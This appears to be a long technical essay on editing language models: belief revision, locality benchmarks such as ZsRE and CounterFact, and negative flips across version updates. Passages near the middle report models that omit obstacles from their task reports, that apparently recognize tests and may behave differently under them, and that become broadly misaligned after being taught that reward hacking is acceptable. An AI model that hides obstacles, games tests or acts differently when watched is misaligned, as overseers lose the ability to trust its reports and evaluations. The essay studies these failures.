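Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. If the anchor contains "Tokyo is in Japan", the tower is now in Japan, and we discard the statement that it is in France. If the anchor instead contains "The Eiffel Tower is in France", then Tokyo is in France. Most people would choose Japan because they know that towers are easier to move than cities, but the edit doesn't include that fact.

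Two simple policies avoid the choice, but Liu and colleagues prove that neither works for an edit that contradicts some but not all of the old knowledge. With an empty anchor, nothing follows from the edit except rewordings of it, so the old statement that the tower is in France remains alongside the new one. The largest anchor keeps every statement that doesn't contradict the edit by itself. Both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" therefore stay, which puts Tokyo in two countries, and in classical logic any statement follows from such a contradiction. Liu and colleagues say that most work on editing uses the empty anchor and that Cohen and colleagues use the largest.

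When its input contains a conflict, a language model becomes less sure of its answer, but it doesn't start asserting everything. Liu and colleagues told models that a city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The probability of the models' top answer fell, and the drop appeared larger for models that reason better.

Their remedy is to describe an event instead of stating a bare fact. They had GPT-3.5 write such events for an existing set of edits, along with five questions about each, including one that the event doesn't settle and that should be answered "I don't know". For Bob, the event might be that he resigned from UPS on Friday and starts at Google's office across the street on Monday. From this we can infer that his old colleagues stay where they are and that he probably won't move house, but we can't infer his salary.

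### Giving up as little as possible

Philosophers study the same choice under the name of belief revision. The dominant theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an ideal reasoner whose beliefs include all their own logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) states its guiding idea: give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. To accept a new statement p, the reasoner first removes enough to stop implying not-p, and then adds p:

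K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The removal step is where the answer stops being unique. Suppose somebody believes three things:

- Alice works at UPS.
- Bob and Alice are coworkers.
- Coworkers have the same employer.

Suppose a person believes that Alice works at UPS, that Alice and Bob are coworkers, and that coworkers have the same employer. Together these beliefs imply that Bob works at UPS. The person then learns that Bob works only at Google. Dropping any one of the three beliefs restores consistency, because Alice could have moved to Google too, she and Bob could no longer be coworkers, or coworkers could have different employers. Since each option drops one belief, a rule to change as few beliefs as possible doesn't determine which one to drop.

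AGM deals with this by adding something from outside. It considers all the largest subsets of the old beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted statement, which it calls remainders. A selection function γ picks the best of them, and the reasoner keeps what the chosen remainders have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p),

where K ⊥ p is the set of remainders. The theory says what a well-behaved selection function looks like but leaves open which one to use. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how entrenched they are, with laws of nature generally above single facts because they explain more. A ranking like this would protect the rule about coworkers, but Alice's job and her being Bob's coworker are both single facts. Someone who knows that Bob resigned will give up one, and someone who knows that Google bought the whole depot will give up the other.

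Even the formal version of "as little as possible" is disputed. AGM requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. You read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discover that the book is a novel, and stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Under the requirement, you would have to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though your only source for that was the novel.

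### What a bare fact leaves out

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing has these difficulties because it is a form of belief revision. They prefer the Bayesian version, in which evidence raises or lowers degrees of belief, but they show that it doesn't determine which other answers an edit should change either.

The right conclusion to draw from a new fact depends on the reasoner's background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about whether all ravens are black. If every raven you have seen was black, and the only object in the world you haven't seen turns out to be a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black. But if billions of other objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two reasoners can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact without either making a mistake. To judge whether an edited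 model has drawn the right conclusion, we would need to know its background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked them.

Another problem is that a fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to ours, but here it is hard to say which one that is. A benchmark would need a correct probability for "Obama is American" after the edit, and there isn't an agreed one. Ordinary negative statements raise the same problem. An edit that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where he lives instead. Similarly, the request "Bob doesn't work at UPS" would, on its own, leave open which of millions of other employers Bob works for, or whether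 he has one.

A typical edit also consists of only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and a new completion, "London", with no source, evidence or earlier conversation. A person who heard this sentence would ask whether somebody had moved the tower or built a copy, or whether the speaker was describing a film, and each explanation has different consequences. Who requests the edit matters too, since we want a developer's corrections to work but may want a model to resist a stranger who is feeding it falsehoods.

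### A test against an exact reasoner

Real facts rarely come with correct probabilities, so Hase and colleagues generated a training text for which they could calculate them. The text used entities and relations from Wikidata and had 204 million tokens, containing 100,000 true facts and some false statements as noise. Some properties depended on others; for instance, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this text, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

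They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It estimates probabilities by counting. For an occupation it considers every place where the person might have studied and weights each one by its probability:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school),

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 60% of an architecture school's graduates are architects, compared with 2% of everyone else. If an edit raises the probability that somebody studied there to 0.95, the probability that this person is an architect becomes 0.95 · 0.6 + 0.05 · 0.02, or about 0.57. The Bayesian model treats an edit as a stated amount of new evidence, either 1,000 extra observations or just enough to make the new fact at least 95% probable. This gives an exact target for every related question.

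Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test cases and edited the language model with a small LoRA update. The telling cases are those in which the edit should also change the answer to a dependent question. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
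| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

By the usual standards this edit is excellent, since the model learned the new fact every time and its answers about other subjects barely changed. But the answers that should have changed as a result of the new fact almost never did. In one case, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer stayed the same. The fall from 97% to 1% probably happened because the right answers changed and the model kept giving the old ones, not because it forgot anything.

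The result is limited because the model is tiny and Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method. They say that a larger model might do better. They also found that the model handled "true", "false", "and" and "or" badly even before the edits, so the editing alone doesn't explain why it failed to label the new fact as true. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can pass every check on the new fact and on other subjects even when the model gets nearly all of the new fact's consequences wrong.

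### Are practical edits easier?

Someone who maintains a real model might object that practical edits are mostly true and local, so puzzles about strange counterfactuals, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Tokyo, matter less. Hase and colleagues partly agree. They note that almost all evaluations turn true answers into false ones, although in normal use we would want to correct false ones. They consider absurd edits, such as saying the moon is made of cheese, mainly useful as stress tests.

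When an edit is true, the facts determine which other answers should change, even if the edit doesn't state those facts. For example, we can look up whether *Cowboy Carter* is a country album, and we can ask Bob whether he has moved house.

The reply is less convincing about what models do. With the "Imagine that" prompt, GPT-3 got 33.3% of the logical consequences right for real, recent facts, against 69.0% for false facts about random entities and 31.0% for false facts about popular ones. The three groups differ in more than whether the facts are true, so this doesn't prove that true edits are harder, but it gives no sign that they are easier. Many practical edits fail to change even the target fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues found that single edits on realistic question-answering data succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports.

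An edit's effects may depend more on whether it adds or overrides something than on whether it is true. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to teach models that exploiting loopholes in training tasks is acceptable, hoping to prevent broader misalignment when the models later learned to exploit them. The models described the practice favorably but became broadly misaligned anyway. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents steer later behavior predictably when they add new associations, but unpredictably when they override existing ones. Their experiment concerns attitudes rather than facts about employers, but correcting a fact also means overriding an existing association.

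Local edits can also have uncertain consequences. If biologists discover a new species and we tell a model that it is a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change. Hase and colleagues point out that experts could reasonably disagree about the new probability, and that averaging their answers would misrepresent them if they fell into two camps. So the reply works for the example of the cheese moon but not for the example of Beyoncé's songs.

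### Scope before invariants

An invariant forbids a change, so we can't write one for a question until we know whether its answer ought to change. For Bob, the sorting might look like this:

| Question | In scope? | Possible invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Bob's wife? | No | The answer stays the same |
| Who are Bob's coworkers? | Yes | None on the old answer |
| Who works at UPS? | Partly | Everyone except Bob stays on the list |
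| Which city does Bob live in? | Depends on how he changed jobs | None until somebody finds out |

Getting the order wrong causes practical problems. Suppose an engineer records the original model's answers to a hundred questions about Bob and uses them as a retain set. The set will include the names of his old coworkers, so training will penalize the model for correctly naming his new ones. Leaving out every question that mentions Bob would avoid this, but it would also remove protection from facts close to the edit, where Huang and colleagues found the most damage.

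For the concise assistant, sorting questions this way helps little, because almost every input is in scope.

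## Ways of writing down what must not change

An edit to a model is meant to change its answers to some questions and leave its answers to the rest unchanged. "Unchanged" can mean that the model gives every possible answer exactly the same probability as before, that it still gives the same answer, that its answer is still correct, or that it gets as many questions right overall. A model can satisfy one of these invariants and violate another, so it matters which one the engineer writes down.

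### Conditions on outputs

The table lists four common conditions on a model's outputs, from strictest to loosest.

| Invariant | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identical outputs | On every input outside the scope, the altered model gives each token the same probability as the original |
| Close outputs | On every input in a retain set, the two models' distributions differ by at most a tolerance ε |
| No negative flips | The altered model gets no test question wrong that the original got right |
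| Average score | The altered model gets at least a stated share of the test questions right |

If only questions about Bob go to an altered copy of the model and all other inputs go to the original, the outputs on those other inputs stay identical. Fine-tuning almost never achieves this. Proving that the outputs are identical requires a certificate, meaning a formal guarantee that covers every input, because no test can try them all.

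A model that meets this condition also gives identical outputs on any retain set that lies entirely outside the scope. But a model can give identical outputs on such a retain set without meeting the condition. In the two-weight network described earlier, one edit corrected Bob's output and kept Alice's but changed Carla's. That edit passes the retain-set test if the set contains only Alice.

Identical distributions on a question rule out a negative flip there, provided both models always give their most likely answer. Close distributions don't, since two nearly tied answers can swap places at a tiny divergence. Whether closeness protects an answer depends on its lead over the runner-up. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, a KL divergence of at most ε means that no answer's probability has moved by more than √(ε/2). In the worst case the leading answer loses that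 much and the runner-up gains that much, so the leader keeps its place if its lead was greater than

2 · √(ε/2) = √(2ε).

With a tolerance of 0.02 nats, any answer that leads by more than 20 percentage points is safe.

This protection requires the tolerance to hold for each question separately. If an engineer limits only the average over 100 questions to 0.02 nats, one question can change by 2 nats while the other 99 don't change at all. A change of 2 nats is enough to cut the probability of a nearly certain answer to about 14%.

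If there are no negative flips on a set of questions, accuracy on that set can't fall, but the distributions may have moved a long way. The probability of a right answer can drop from 0.99 to 0.51 without a flip, and a user whose system samples from the probabilities will then get a wrong answer about half the time. Requiring only that the average score not fall allows even more change, because new right answers can make up for new wrong ones. These implications assume that the conditions apply to the same questions, since a model with no negative flips on a hundred coding tasks may have become worse at translation.

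Conditions that compare the altered model with the original don't need an answer key, but they also preserve the original's mistakes. Conditions on correctness leave room for improvement but require an answer key. For the edit to Bob's employer, it is suitable to require that outputs on questions about other people stay close to the original model's. The concise assistant needs conditions on correctness.

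### Limits on movement inside the model

Engineers can also limit how far the weights or activations move. If the weights don't move at all, and nobody changes the input or adds a steering vector, the outputs are identical. When the weights do move, the distance doesn't reliably predict how much the outputs change. In the two-weight network, raising the first weight by 1 doesn't change Carla's output, but raising the second by 1 doubles it. Weights can also move a long way without changing any output, as when someone swaps two neurons in a layer together with all their connections. A small enough change to the weights does keep the outputs close, but how small it must be depends on the network and the input.

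Activations near the end of the computation determine the output more directly. If the final residual stream and the step that turns it into probabilities are both unchanged, the probabilities are unchanged too. But even small differences in these activations can still reverse the order of nearly tied answers.

A requirement written in words, such as "the answer still covers every part of the question", can apply to cases that nobody listed, but it can't be placed in this ranking until somebody decides how to score it.

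### Editing and unlearning as one problem

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write knowledge editing and machine unlearning as the same problem. They collect inputs where the output should change in a set Q⁺ and inputs where it should stay the same in a set Q⁻. Write p(x) for the original model's output distribution on input x and p′(x) for the altered model's. The alteration must satisfy

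d(p′(x), q(x)) ≤ η for every x in Q⁺,

d(p′(x), p(x)) ≤ ε for every x in Q⁻,

where q(x) is the wanted distribution, d is a measure of distance such as KL divergence, and η and ε are tolerances. Editing and unlearning differ only in q. To edit Bob's employer, q would put nearly all the probability on Google. To unlearn it, q would be neutral and favor no employer in particular.

To train a model, Luo and colleagues turn these conditions into one sum to minimize:

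L(Q⁺) + λ · L(Q⁻) + μ · R.

Here L(Q⁺) measures how far the outputs meant to change are from the wanted ones, L(Q⁻) measures how far the outputs meant to stay the same have drifted, and R measures how far the weights have moved. The engineer chooses λ and μ, which set how much L(Q⁻) and R count.

Methods that share a formula can still behave differently. Luo and colleagues tested one editing method (AlphaEdit) and one unlearning method (ReLearn) on 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion weights. Editing tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond the target. Because they tested only one method of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from editing and unlearning in general rather than from these two methods. Despite its name, the "retain set" in their unlearning experiments held the updated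 facts, so it protected the change from being undone but did not protect the original knowledge.

### Hard constraints and penalties

The two inequalities are hard constraints, so an alteration that exceeds a tolerance fails, whatever else it achieves. The sum penalizes drift instead, so enough progress toward the target can make up for it.

The two-weight network shows the difference. Suppose the engineer may change only the first weight, by an amount t. Bob's output becomes 2 + t and should be 3. Alice's becomes 2 + 0.6t and should still be 2. With squared errors, the engineer minimizes

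(1 − t)² + λ · (0.6t)²,

which is smallest at t = 1 / (1 + 0.36λ).

| λ | Bob (should be 3) | Alice (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.74 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 2.03 | 2.02 |

Any λ above zero leaves Bob short of the target and Alice away from her old value. A larger λ keeps Alice closer to her old value, but only by giving up most of the edit. Suppose the engineer instead sets a hard limit of 0.1 on Alice's drift. The best permitted t is then 1/6, which makes Bob's output 2.17. If Bob's output must also be exactly 3, no value of t works, and the engineer learns that the two demands conflict. Minimizing the sum always yields some compromise, so somebody has to check whether the resulting numbers are acceptable.

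Penalties are popular anyway because they are much easier to train with. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, began with the hard constraint that a new model should have no negative flips on a chosen set. They loosened it to a limit C on the rate of flips, and then replaced the limit with a penalty. A count of flips moves in jumps. A small adjustment to the weights usually flips no answer at all, so the count gives training no direction to follow. Xie and colleagues therefore substituted quantities that change smoothly, either the KL divergence from the old model or the distance between the two models' internal representations of a sentence. With the divergence D, the objective is

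training loss + α · (D − C),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. Once α is fixed, α · C is a constant, and subtracting a constant makes no difference to which weights are best. The limit that the engineer chose has dropped out of the problem. To enforce it, the engineer has to measure the flips after training, and then reject the model or try again with a different α.

Xie and colleagues tested the penalty with BERT, an early language model, on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. When they retrained the same model, the average share of negative flips was 4.31% without the penalty and 2.99% with it. But on two of the seven tasks the share rose with the penalty, from 3.56% to 4.32% on one and from 2.35% to 2.47% on the other. They applied the penalty to training examples and counted flips on different ones, so even a perfect score in training would not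 have guaranteed any particular result on the test.

### Negative flips

Someone who replaces a model with a newer version usually wants higher accuracy and hopes that the answers that were right will stay right. Suppose both versions answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 |

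Accuracy rises from 80 to 85, and yet 10 answers that used to be correct are now wrong. The 15 improvements hide them. In general,

new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips,

so the two accuracies reveal only the difference between the two kinds of flip. Scores of 80 and 85 would be compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 15.

Papers report the rate in two ways. Xie and colleagues divide by all the questions, which gives 10 out of 100, or 10%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions that the old model got right, which gives 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The gap is wider when the old model is less accurate. If it had answered only 40 questions correctly, the same 10 flips would give 10% and 25%. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.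 The second rate is closer to what a user notices, because it is the chance that a question the old model answered correctly now gets a wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues found that answers can flip from right to wrong even when nobody means to change the model's behavior. They fine-tuned BERT twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, average accuracy was 86.03% both times, but 4.17% of all answers went from right to wrong. On a task with pairs of questions, moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of answers still flipped from right to wrong, about eight times the gain.

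Retraining alone produces flips, so a strict ban on them would forbid even replacing a model with a retrained copy. Some flips are due to chance, and averaging can reduce them. When Xie and colleagues trained five models and took a majority vote, the average share of flips after retraining fell from 4.31% to 1.90%, even though the vote did not use the old model. The vote helped less when they moved to the larger model, reducing the share from 4.57% to 3.63%. The penalty for departing from the old model worked better in that case, reducing it to 2.91%.

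Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that negative flips leave out changes that users care about. The flip rate excludes cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, but users may have learned to work around the old mistake and not expect the new one. They therefore also count every case in which the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one. In the example, if 3 of the 5 questions that both models got wrong have different wrong answers, the rate rises from 10% to 13%.

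A summary of a conversation is seldom simply right or wrong, so flips must be defined differently for summaries. Echterhoff and colleagues score summaries from the old and new versions by their similarity to a reference, and count a regression whenever the new version's score is lower. This count treats trivial and serious drops alike, so they also report the average size of the drops.

To reduce flips, they train a compatibility adapter, a small set of weights added to the new model. At each token of the training text, the adapter learns to imitate the new model if the adapter's own prediction is already correct, and the old model if it isn't. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in a language-understanding task after an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Like the penalty on BERT, the adapter reduces flips but doesn't limit how many can occur.

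### Which answers will go wrong

If engineers could predict the flips, they could have a person check those answers or send those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this in August 2026 on six pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by 4 to 29 points, but every pair still had flips. For instance, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

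Their baseline ranked answers by risk using only the new model's confidence in each answer. They then checked whether adding another signal, such as how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's, improved the ranking. They scored each ranking by the chance that a random negative flip ranks as riskier than a random answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

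No signal worked best in every case. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85 in the five main pairs. On harder mathematics and on code, also using the shift in output probabilities often helped. But on simpler mathematics problems, that shift alone scored only between 0.51 and 0.65, so a large shift there was weak evidence that the answer had gone wrong. Combining several measures of change rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

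The old model's low confidence in an answer only partly predicts whether that answer will flip. It predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but hardly at all on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks (0.44 to 0.64). The HumanEval results rest on only 10 to 17 flips per pair, so their exact values are unreliable.

These scores also depend on already knowing which of the old model's answers were right. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong.

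Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In an update of Google's Gemma, this caught 29.4% of the flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In an update of Llama 3, it caught 30.8% of the flips on another set of programming tasks but produced no clear net gain, because using the old model also loses right answers that only the new model gives. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an engineer who had to choose beforehand might do worse.

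### GPT-6.2 Astra

A model's overall results can hold steady while a specific behavior gets worse. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

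An invariant about the average over all the alignment tests could easily have held here, even though one requiring each test to stay at its old level would have failed. The lost behavior is also easy to state in words: "the model reports whatever stopped it from finishing". People who hand a task to a model rely on its report to know whether the work is done, so losing this behavior matters more to them than a small change in an average. OpenAI found the problem because it had tests for that behavior; the written sentence alone wouldn't have revealed it.

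In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the release's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that similar scores mean similar behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did, and a model that behaves differently under test could keep its scores while its ordinary behavior gets worse. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so treats equal scores as a decline. The scores can't confirm or refute this judgment about a trend, because an invariant about test results doesn't cover what the model does outside the tests.

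OpenAI responded to the unreported obstacles by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced the omissions. Someone who uses the same model through another tool without those instructions presumably still gets reports that omit obstacles more often.

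## How unintended changes are measured

Papers on knowledge editing usually check for collateral changes with one of two question sets, ZsRE or CounterFact. Both include questions about facts that the edit should have left alone, and the share of these that the edited model passes is reported as its locality. The two sets define passing differently, and neither definition tests exactly whether the model's answer is the same as before the edit.

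### Matching a reference answer

ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering task. *PMET* (2023) reprints one of its records, about Watts Humphrey. The edit should change the university he attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and a rephrased question checks whether the model still gives the new answer. To test locality, the record also includes an unrelated question with a reference answer. A typical one is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with the answer "Hugo Weaving".

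*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to score whether a model's answer matches the reference. Under strict match, the model must produce the exact reference string, so "MIT" fails if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Token accuracy is more lenient, and more common with ZsRE. The tester feeds the model the question followed by the reference answer, and checks at each position in the answer whether the next reference token is the model's top prediction.

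Suppose a person works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but a model asked for their employer would start its answer with "Stanford". The test marks the first token wrong, then gives the model the correct token, "Massachusetts". Almost any model will continue with "Institute", "of" and "Technology", so if each word is one token, the model scores 75% even though it would have named the wrong employer.

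ZsRE's unrelated questions also rarely cover the facts an edit is most likely to damage. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested seven editors on GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME. The original model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and the edited versions answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. Meng and colleagues point out that the questions come from a huge range of facts, while an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects, so they did not conclude that all seven editors were harmless.

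### Comparing two answers about a neighbor

They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each ask for a false fact. The locality questions concern neighbors, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is true. In one of their examples, the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Robert Millikan was a physicist too, so he can serve as a neighbor, and the edited model passes if

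P(physics | Millikan's field is) > P(medicine | Millikan's field is).

This test separates the editors much better. The original GPT-2 XL passed on 78.1% of neighbors, and the version edited with ROME passed on 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 40.4%, and one editor that learns to predict weight changes lowered it to 5.5%.

The comparison detects the new answer spreading to other subjects, but it can miss almost any other change. Suppose that for Millikan, the probability of physics falls from 0.30 to 0.06 while the probability of medicine rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The model still passes, although the right answer has lost four-fifths of its probability. The comparison also ignores all other answers. In Meng and colleagues' samples, the original GPT-2 XL described Millikan as an astronomer and one fine-tuned version described him as a biologist, a change that comparing physics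 with medicine might not detect.

Later benchmarks fill some of the gaps. CounterFact's neighbors are always other subjects, so for Bob they would include other UPS employees but not the fact of who his wife is. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds a separate score for unrelated facts like that one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the neighbor questions harder by putting the edited statement in front of them, as in "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Robert Millikan's area of work is". Ordinary documents often mention similar people together, so this test is probably closer to how people use a model.

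### What the model answered before the edit

Both tests use the reference answer as a stand-in for what the model used to say. Liu and colleagues checked how good a stand-in it is. They took 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them before any editing, and asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, whether each response agreed with the reference. Only about 33% did. They then applied the standard scores to the same unedited model, and repeated the exercise for CounterFact:

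| Questions | Share of questions | Strict match | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, model agreed with the reference | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| ZsRE, model disagreed | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, model agreed | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, model disagreed | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

The lenient score is token accuracy for ZsRE and the comparison of two answers for CounterFact. The model was unedited, so a measure of preservation should give 100% in every row.

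Strict match on ZsRE is close to zero even where the model has the right answer, because a chat model seldom replies with exactly the reference string. Token accuracy is almost as high where the model lacks the knowledge (37.6%) as where it has it (40.6%), so nearly all of the score comes from something other than knowledge, such as how predictable the end of a name is given its beginning. GPT-5 nano will have misjudged some responses, but it would have had to misjudge a great many to produce a gap that small by accident.

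A model can even score higher on unrelated questions after editing than before. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to a recent model that had originally got 41.6% of the unrelated ZsRE questions right. After editing with UnKE, it got 49.9% right. Cai and colleagues explain that the score counts newly right answers along with preserved ones, so it can hide answers that became wrong. They have a reason to favor this explanation, because the model scored only 38.3% with their own editor, below its original score. But the explanation must be at least partly correct, since perfect preservation would have left the score at 41.6%.

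In Liu and colleagues' tests, strict match on ZsRE rose from 0.2% before editing to 10.0% after 2,000 edits with an editor called AdaEdit. Some of this gain may come from a change in format, because 2,000 edits with short answers could teach a chat model to answer briefly.

### Measuring against the model's earlier behavior

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answer. They define locality on a question q as the similarity between the model's behavior before and after the edit, and measure the deviation

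L(q) = d( f(q), f′(q) ),

where f(q) is the original model's output distribution, f′(q) is the edited model's, and d is a measure of distance. One choice for d is KL divergence. Because a figure like 0.4 nats means little to most people, they add a score called top-k overlap:

overlap = |S ∩ S′| / k,

where S and S′ are the k likeliest tokens before and after the edit. Suppose that the five likeliest ways to begin an answer to "Where does Alice work?" were "UPS", "She", "Alice", "At" and "The", and that after an edit about Bob, "Google" has replaced "At". The top-5 overlap is 80%. If "UPS" is still in first place, the top-1 overlap is 100%.

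To find out which scores respond to real differences in preservation, they used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes thousands of facts at once. MEMIT penalizes changes to the model's internal responses to a sample of other text, with a weight λ. Liu and colleagues made the same 2,000 edits with different values of λ. Some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| λ | CounterFact: two-answer comparison | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: top-1 overlap |
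|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual setting does almost no harm according to the standard scores, yet it changed the most likely first token on more than half of the unrelated ZsRE questions. KL divergence and the overlap scores ranked all the settings in exactly the same order as did the amount the edits had disturbed the model internally. For token accuracy on ZsRE, Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.60 with that disturbance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they omit the sign, and the table shows that token accuracy mostly rose as preservation weakened.

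The choice of score can reverse a ranking of editors. Liu and colleagues compared ten editors on ZsRE, and AdaEdit came first on both strict match and token accuracy. But its top-1 overlap was 13.8%, so it changed the most likely first token on about 86% of the questions it was supposed to leave alone.

Two things weaken the case against the older tests. First, MEMIT's penalty limits changes inside the model, so a score that measures change in the output was always likely to follow the penalty more closely than a score that measures correctness. Second, CounterFact's comparison does respond to large enough damage. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 85.8% to 68.5% as λ went down, and it ranked the settings perfectly. The evidence against ZsRE's token accuracy is much stronger than the evidence against CounterFact's comparison.

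The new scores measure only the first token after the question, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so they miss errors that appear later in an answer. They also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless rewording. If the edited model starts with "Hugo" where the original started with "The", that counts as a change even though both go on to name Hugo Weaving. This also makes the scores unsuitable for the concise assistant, whose wording is meant to change.

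### Same answers, random text and general benchmarks

Tests for unintended changes also have to check the right places. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) checked three in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. To stop models from reciting passages from their training text, they edited a few of the vectors that feed-forward networks add to the residual stream. For example, if a model continues "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" with the rest of Jane Austen's sentence, the edit might make the next word, "single", less likely at that point.

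The narrowest check is a same-answer control, which tests the altered model on other contexts where "single" is the right next token and the original model predicted it. For Bob, the equivalent would be sentences about other things where "UPS" is correct. A wider check measures the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions on random text. The widest uses general benchmarks, in this case tests of common sense, science and factual recall.

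On OLMo-7B, the edits damaged 19.31% of the same-answer controls with at most five vector updates per passage, and 53.34% with up to twenty. The five-update edits changed scores on the general benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage.

Most of this gap arises because few benchmark questions need the affected word. If an edit breaks 19% of the contexts that need the word, and one benchmark question in 2,000 needs it, the expected loss is 0.19 / 2,000, or about 0.01 percentage points, which is far below the noise in any benchmark. Same-answer controls detect the damage because every context in them needs the word. For the same reason, they can't measure how much the damage matters to an ordinary user, who may rarely need the word.

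General benchmarks become informative after many edits. When Hakimi and colleagues applied 50 five-update edits to OLMo-7B one after another, benchmark scores fell by at most 2.2 points. After 100 edits, common-sense scores had fallen by 14.8 points and factual-recall scores by 15.3, so extrapolating from the first 50 edits would have badly underestimated the damage. The order of the edits also mattered a lot, with one order barely affecting the model's ability to predict ordinary text and another ruining it.

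Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found a similar pattern with older methods. Most of these methods preserved Llama-2-7B's benchmark scores for fewer than 20 edits, and after 10,000 consecutive edits the models tested answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Newer methods preserve scores through more edits. A model edited with Cai and colleagues' editor, which changes only a separate table of stored word sequences, kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. Its score fell by more than the average on one of the six, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

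### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

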